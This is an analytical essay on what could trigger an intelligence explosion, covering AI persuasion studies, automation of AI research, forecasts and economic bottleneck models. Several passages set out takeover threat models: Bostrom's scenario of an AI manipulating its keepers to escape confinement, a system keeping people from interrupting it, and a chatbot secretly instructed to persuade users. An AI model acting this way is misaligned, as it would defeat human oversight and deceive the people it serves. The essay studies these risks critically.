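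In a further experiment, they trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its output showed more self-questioning and self-contradiction as its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. A version first trained on dialogues between several characters learned faster than one first trained on monologues, reaching 38 percent accuracy when the other had reached 28. The version with neither preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

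Evans and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. The experiments that changed the amount of conversation used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles, and the evidence for the full-sized models is correlational.

It is also unclear how social the behaviour is. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the same model's reasoning without invoking characters. In its account, the model defines the problem, breaks it into parts and solves them. "Wait, that can't be right" could be one voice contradicting another or one reasoner checking its work, and Kim and colleagues decline to choose between these readings. Either way, all the voices come from one model and draw on the same knowledge, whereas human groups benefit from discussion largely because their members know different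 things.

Even if internal debate does make models reason better, that would be a finding about systems that learned from human writing, which is full of arguments. The claims that living in groups enlarged primate brains and that bureaucracy made Sumer more intelligent would still need their own historical evidence. The finding may even count against Evans and colleagues' conclusion. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a single large system might get many of the benefits of a society without having one, which is close to the picture they reject.

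### Bostrom's six superpowers

The argument from power is based on what a system could do with its abilities, regardless of how it acquired them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists his six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom says a system has one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

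Social manipulation would let a system recruit human supporters, persuade its keepers to release it from a closed computer, and influence governments. But Bostrom thinks intelligence amplification is the ability that most clearly yields the others. A system with it could redesign itself until it acquired the remaining five, including any social skill it lacked at first. He also says a superb strategist might reach the same point through a plan that used human programmers. He warns against assuming that an AI that starts out like a clever but awkward engineer would stay that way.

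In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system first improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and only then uses its social skill to escape confinement and find helpers. He therefore treats social skill mainly as a result of an intelligence explosion and a way of exploiting it.

A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that social skill could also come first, because a system with superhuman social skill could get human AI researchers to work for it. The system could also raise money by other means and hire them. This is a coherent route to an intelligence explosion, but social skill would be enough only if those researchers, given enough money and encouragement, could build the self-improving system. Skill at recruiting would help less if such a system were harder to build.

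### AI against expert persuaders

Nobody has tested an AI system for social skill near the level Bostrom describes, but researchers have compared current systems with the most persuasive people they could find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

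AI moved opinion further than every human group, even though the researchers gave the humans considerable help. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
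|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own. Normally it wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. AI's advantage appears to come mostly from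 volume, and there is little sign that it understands people better than a champion debater does.

AI also increased charitable giving in the fourth experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

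### Persuasion outside the laboratory

The people in these experiments had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour discussing a topic someone else had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people haven't agreed to this. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used as a general assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

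Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert version brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who encountered the arguments, the effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A typical covert mention of basic income was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users of the covert version were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing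 to keep using it. A company that pushed harder, or trained a model for covert persuasion, might have a larger effect, but with a greater risk that people would notice.

Large-scale political campaigns have shown little sign of AI persuasion either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many other factors affect elections and voters can't converse with an advertisement. His figures on AI canvassing by text message are more relevant. In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of the voters contacted replied.

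People are much easier to influence when they come to a chatbot with a decision to make. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive had less influence than the chatbots.

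*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Bostrom's superpower includes both. The political experiments mostly measured persuasion, though participants were poor at telling which of the AI's claims were false.

### Does persuasion produce better AI?

One objection to the argument from power is that persuasion changes who holds power without improving any AI system. A perfectly persuasive machine could move a billion dollars from one company to another or turn a government against its rivals, and the best AI system in the world might be no better afterward.

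One reply is that research needs money and staff, and persuasion can bring in both. This would speed up AI research if the money and staff came from outside the field. But each new investor adds resources only once, and people are already good at persuading investors to fund AI. For the process to reinforce itself, the extra research would have to repeatedly make the system better at raising money, and the supply of money is limited.

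A better reply is that research is collective work. Scientists divide up problems, criticise each other's results and talk colleagues out of bad ideas, and AI developers now run research agents in teams too. On this view, social skill helps make research productive. But research teams need a different skill from the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. An agent that won arguments by making 37 claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, would make its team worse. Good collaborators know what their colleagues know and change their minds when the evidence is against them, and none of the persuasion experiments tested these abilities.

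Persuasion matters more for whether people could stop an intelligence explosion than for how one would start. Jilk thought a system would need to understand people well enough to keep them from interrupting it. The small effects that Velez and colleagues found are not very reassuring here, because engineers who oversee an AI system have to read what it writes, so they are more like the people who agreed to an open conversation.

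The debates inside reasoning models are closer to what a research team does, since their purpose is to reach the right answer. But in the training experiments, a program could immediately check every solution and reward the habits that led to correct ones, while researchers who disagree about which experiment to run have no such program.

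## The case for skill at AI research

Unlike conversation or persuasion, AI research improves AI directly, so a system that is good at it makes better AI.

Good's 1965 argument began with a machine better than people at every intellectual activity, but it depends on only one of those activities, designing machines. A machine that surpassed people at design but was poor at law or poetry would still produce a better successor.

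Around 2000 Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a program designed to understand and improve itself. It might start well below human level at most things, provided it was good enough at this one. Bostrom's "intelligence amplification" superpower is much the same ability. Writers now usually mean the AI R&D that companies do, with experiments and training runs. A system that talked awkwardly and could not control a robot arm might still cross this threshold.

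Superhuman skill at AI research alone is easier to achieve than the abilities of Good's machine, which was better than people at everything from the start. But a system with only this skill still has to produce successors that are good at other things, and it might only produce better AI researchers.

### Why the argument is about software

AI can improve through hardware (more and better chips) or software (algorithms, data, code and ways of organising research). In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on an explosion driven by software alone. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

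One reason for the focus on AI research is that a company can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, while a better chip needs years of design, manufacturing and construction before it fills a data centre. A way to run an existing model more cheaply takes effect at once, but a better method for training models from scratch may need a new training run, and the longest runs take three months or more.

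Another reason is that success in AI research is often easy to measure. A program can check whether code runs, how long training takes or how many test questions a model gets right. AI agents can therefore try a change, see the result and keep what works, whereas a biologist may wait months for an experiment to finish. Chan and colleagues add that the work is mostly digital, that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it, and that automating it would give them a large advantage over competitors.

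AI systems can complete much longer tasks when the results are easy to check. Researchers often describe a system's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's standard set of tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, time horizons are only a half to a third as long as on METR's set. They are therefore some 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on ordinary company work, so much of AI research evidently lacks the clear measures of success that make it look easy to automate.

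### Millions of AI researchers

The software argument also relies on how many AI researchers a company could run at once. Training a human expert takes decades, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's computing power could already support the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

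Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. They allow for the day's work taking ten times more or fewer tokens, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands.

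This calculation assumes that every token goes to research and none to paying customers. It also bases its figure for a day's work on models that were not expert researchers, and an expert system might need to write far more. But even if OpenAI gave research only 1 percent of its capacity, the central estimate would still be 200,000 and the lowest 20,000.

It's much less certain how much these researchers would achieve. Many would duplicate each other's work, some problems have to be solved in sequence, and all the researchers would need computing power for their experiments. Twenty million human researchers sharing one company's chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Chan and colleagues argue that numbers still matter, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

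The workforce would also grow without new chips, because software improvements reduce the computing power each AI researcher needs. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software accounted for all of this, the same chips could run 100 times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years. Better hardware accounts for part of the fall, so it would take longer. For comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow 100-fold.

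### Code, experiments and direction

AI research involves writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, illustrates how these kinds of work differ through the stages of an engineer's career. A new employee gets a defined task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and must work out a method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

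By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing most of the company's code and could match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments. Favaro and Clark report that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

In one project, agents based on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success as the share of a performance gap that each method closed. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, their result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The project shows AI developing and testing methods very well, but only after people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

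### The AI 2027 milestones

The best-known account of how AI might progress through these parts of research is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It starts with a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research better and faster than the best human engineers. The coder speeds up the development of a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments, and the AI researchers then build superintelligence. In the scenario, all of this happens during 2027.

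The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since revised the milestones and now define two of them by what a company would rather give up. This is easier to picture than a multiple of human skill.

| Milestone in the 2025 scenario | Milestone in current forecasts | Current definition |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Automated Coder (slightly less demanding) | A company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
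| Superhuman AI researcher | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligence | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, then superintelligence | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions compare AI working alone with people working without AI. A company could therefore reach either milestone while its human staff still contributed something that AI could not.

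The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. At publication, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year but thought a later date more likely than not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028, and those of others on the team as the later 2020s or early 2030s. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

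In August the AI Futures Project added a simple way to calculate that date from uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

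Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In January, Lifland's median forecast for that second milestone was 2035.

The main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that happening so soon. They now forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration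 anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so these forecasts rely heavily on one rough estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that growth in computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. He also points out that METR's estimate covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often accept that AI research will be automated, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. METR's estimate gives them no reason to change their minds, because evidence of faster AI research cannot show whether other fields will keep pace. Writers left that question open when they narrowed Good's premise to a single ability.

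### What AI researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses or nonprofits. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they discussed how AI would speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and what milestones would show that one was coming. They also discussed whether companies would release such systems, what the risks were, and whether there should be "red lines" that trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

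Seventeen described a path much like the AI 2027 milestones, in which AI masters coding, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Most company researchers thought incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong one after another. Academics recalled decades of broken promises in AI, and one said that raising the subject in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics also noted that AI companies have an incentive to impress investors.

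Participants were also split on red lines, and some preferred rules requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep AI capable of such research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it.

These numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, sought those who had worked on or thought about the subject, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that companies reported in 2026. The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. In 15 of the interviews, supporters and sceptics alike distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

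### Is research taste the last barrier?

Researchers call this harder part "research taste", meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. A PhD student in the interviews argued that it is a real barrier because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but language models tend to learn what is typical in their data. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance. Two other participants thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.

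Recent tests fit this picture fairly well. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the best model used computing power more than twice as efficiently as human experts, but it was designing experiments for problems that people had set. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI proposals fell well short of what human researchers went on to publish, although that comparison gives no credit for good ideas that no human researcher had.

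Anthropic's Favaro and Clark reply that AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas. Inventions such as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work. They think progress will keep accelerating even if Claude never acquires good taste, because people can focus on setting direction, which is a small share of the work, while AI does the rest.

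That last step is too strong. Suppose that setting direction takes 5 percent of a team's time and AI does everything else instantly. The team then works 20 times as fast, which is the limit while people still set all the direction. If the share is 1 percent, the limit is 100 times. Automation without taste would therefore give a large but limited speed-up, and an explosion beyond that limit would need AI to set some of the direction too.

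Favaro and Clark also suggest that taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because people can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, while a research direction may take months to produce results. Nobody usually finds out what the rejected alternative would have produced, either. An AI system can practise by running thousands of small, fast experiments and learning which guesses were right, but it may not learn from them which questions matter at a larger scale.

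Taste might also be a matter of degree. In August, Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a typical researcher's. If he is right, an AI system with typical taste would learn about a quarter as much from its experiments as one with a top researcher's taste, which would slow research but not stop it. How quickly AI gains taste then matters more than whether it has any. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland called that speed "by far the most important parameter for takeoff". When he replaced Kokotajlo's estimate of it with his own lower one and changed nothing else, the predicted time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

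## The case that breadth matters more than any one skill

Technological progress depends on many abilities besides conversation, social skill and AI research. On one view, no single ability is decisive, because the kinds of work that machines still do badly limit how fast the whole process can go. Any threshold would then come only when AI can do nearly everything the process needs, however well it does one part.

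This contradicts what *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) calls "almost the default story of AI progress", in which AI automates AI research and soon after becomes superintelligent in every field.

### Uneven ability

Today's AI systems are very good at some hard tasks but unreliable at some easy ones. In 2026 AI produced a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. In November, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

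The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each containing four versions of the same problem. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the share of families in which a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers without a miss. This estimate averaged 85.8 percent for the top five models and was highest for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure.

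Small error rates also compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't find and fix its own errors, will complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37 percent of the time.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Giving models more time to reason hardly helped with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of families it answered with full consistency rose from 55 to 98 percent in mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 67 to 70 percent in vision. People, by contrast, did better on the visual questions than on the mathematical ones.

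Different models also tend to fail in the same ways. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another visual test, traced 53 percent of failures to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason. This weakens the argument that relies on millions of AI researchers, because extra copies of a model have the same weaknesses and a competitor's model may have them too.

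These results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. They also gave the models no tools, such as code for enlarging part of a picture. The people who tried the questions were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. Models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 was fully consistent on 50 percent of families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 74 percent.

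The case for breadth therefore needs a reason to think that a small gap can hold back the whole process, and a list of odd failures doesn't provide one. A system that miscounts mugs can still write training code, and a person can read the occasional chart for it.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains if part of a program has to run one step at a time. This principle, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to research teams. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project goes at most 5 times faster, however good AI becomes at its own part. By the same calculation, a team that spends 5 percent of its time setting direction can go at most 20 times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly.

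More generally, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

If AI completes its tasks instantly, most of the gain in speed comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating the first 80 percent raises the maximum speed from 1 to 5 times the original, while automating the last 1 percent removes a limit of 100 times. If this is right, AI could take over most of a research laboratory's work without producing anything like an explosion, and automating a few more tasks could then make an enormous difference.

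The law assumes that every task is necessary and that the mix of tasks stays fixed, but teams change how they work. If coding takes almost no time, a team might run fifty rough experiments instead of spending a week choosing the best one, and so need less human judgement for each result. The law also assumes that people work at their old speed, though AI advice could make them faster. Both effects would raise the limit, while new human work, such as checking what AI has written, would lower it.

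The share *p* is also hard to measure, because it refers to working time before automation. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026. By August, AI was completing 26 percent of the company's R&D work with no more than high-level human supervision. Neither figure is exactly *p*, but using them as *p* would give limits of 5 and about 1.4, respectively.

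### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, output depends on many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti call these essential tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3.

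Suppose AI makes output unlimited in tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same limits as Amdahl's law, but with shares of cost instead of shares of time. If σ is 0.3, the limits are much lower. Automating 80 percent of the economy would only double output, and automating 95 percent would multiply it by 3.6. The limits are lower partly because the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, whereas in the research project the whole team moves to those tasks.

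Jones and Tonetti estimate that the cognitive work AI might do accounts for about a third of GDP. Automating all of it with unlimited productivity would raise GDP by only 18 percent. That result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were three-quarters, the same change would more than triple GDP.

Jones and Tonetti find some support for this view in American economic history. They estimate that if machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. On this estimate, growth came much more from machines taking over new tasks than from machines getting better at the tasks they already did. But Jones and Tonetti dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how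 much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They also simulate the future in two ways. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In both simulations, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone.

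In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which people always do 3 percent of tasks with one in which machines eventually do everything. Growth explodes only in the second, but the two growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures in that period whether an explosion was coming.

The model leaves out the case that matters most to AI companies, in which AI research becomes fully automated while the rest of the economy lags behind. This is because it uses a single process of automation for both producing goods and finding new ideas.

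### Automation that outruns the drag

The model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) allows for breadth to matter more than any one skill. It includes several research sectors, such as software and computer hardware, and progress in one makes the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback are together strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

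In the simplest version of the model, AI needs to automate only 13 percent of tasks in every sector to set off explosive growth, so it doesn't need breadth in the ordinary sense of covering most tasks. Automating 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in which the four economists explain the model, says that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

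The 13 percent figure depends on setting σ at 1, which means that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and agree with Jones and Tonetti that bottlenecks are important, but they argue that AI can offset their effect if it takes over new tasks fast enough. If AI can do only a fixed set of tasks, each extra AI worker adds less than the one before, because human tasks increasingly limit output.

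Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how work could keep getting faster even if people never stop doing some of it. Suppose people do 20 percent of the work and their share halves every year, to 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. The maximum speed-up then doubles each year, from 5 times to 10, 20 and 40.

The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how quickly AI will remove weak links, and less about whether they matter. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that the case for a slow spread holds only if AI needs far more computing power and data to do every job than to start speeding up growth. Chan and colleagues say there is no good evidence yet on which tasks in AI research will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the research down.

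Davidson and colleagues also warn that crossing the threshold might not be noticeable. If the feedback is only slightly stronger than an explosion requires, "many decades" could pass before output runs away. A simplified formula from Jones and Tonetti shows why. If growth starts at a rate *g* and Φ is the strength of the feedback, with an explosion possible above 1, output becomes infinite after

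1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × *g*) years.

In the computer-industry simulation, Φ is 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2 percent, which leads to a singularity in 23 years. With Φ at 1.1 and the same initial growth, it would take about 240 years. Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere could bring a singularity within six years, but that calculation leaves out bottlenecks.

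### Scores for general ability

Most attempts to measure breadth start by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the range of abilities that people have. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework rates systems by the share of skilled people they outperform. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI does better than half of the people skilled at a task, an "expert" one does better than 90 percent, and a superintelligent one does better than everyone. At each level, the system has to do this across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging its own work. The framework's 2025 update rated AI as "emerging", which is below "competent".

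The phrase "a wide range" doesn't specify how many tasks a system may fail. Public arguments about AGI are often even less precise. On September 6, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* took this to mean OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

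Marcus had helped write a much more exact definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

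| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the official page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only these two models, both well behind the current ones.

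GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which means it could not keep learning from experience as people do. Models partly make up for this by processing a very large amount of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they break down on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Still, an AI that kept thorough notes might be able to do AI research without human-like memory, just as human researchers manage without being able to multiply large numbers in their heads.

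Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system might score 90 and still be crippled by amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding the scores at all, because strength in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. Adding scores assumes that abilities can substitute for one another, while multiplying them assumes that each one is essential. GPT-5 gets 57 by addition and zero by multiplication, and neither number measures how close it was to doing AI research on its own.

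Extrapolating the total score is no more reliable. None of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from storing memories, and a system that scored zero there could never get above 90. Yet a straight line through the two models' scores, based on their release dates 29 months apart, would reach 100 around the beginning of 2029.

### Different sets of abilities could each be enough

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala drew a different conclusion from uneven ability, arguing in his 2018 book chapter "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" that AI could become dangerous by any of several routes. A system might need only one crucial capability, such as cyberwarfare, biological weapons design or social manipulation, and could acquire it long before becoming superintelligent in general. Similarly, a system with one of Bostrom's superpowers might use it to gain others.

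A threshold that requires every ability is much less likely to be reached than one that requires any single ability. Suppose there are four abilities and AI has an independent 20 percent chance of acquiring each by some date. The chance of acquiring all four is 0.16 percent, while the chance of acquiring at least one is 59 percent. In practice, the same improvements in models tend to raise many abilities together, so the chances are correlated and the two figures are closer.

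Sotala was writing about catastrophe, which can require less breadth than runaway progress. Jones says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. A working economy needs every link in the chain, but an attacker has to break only one. A system that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else might add little to economic growth and still be able to hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

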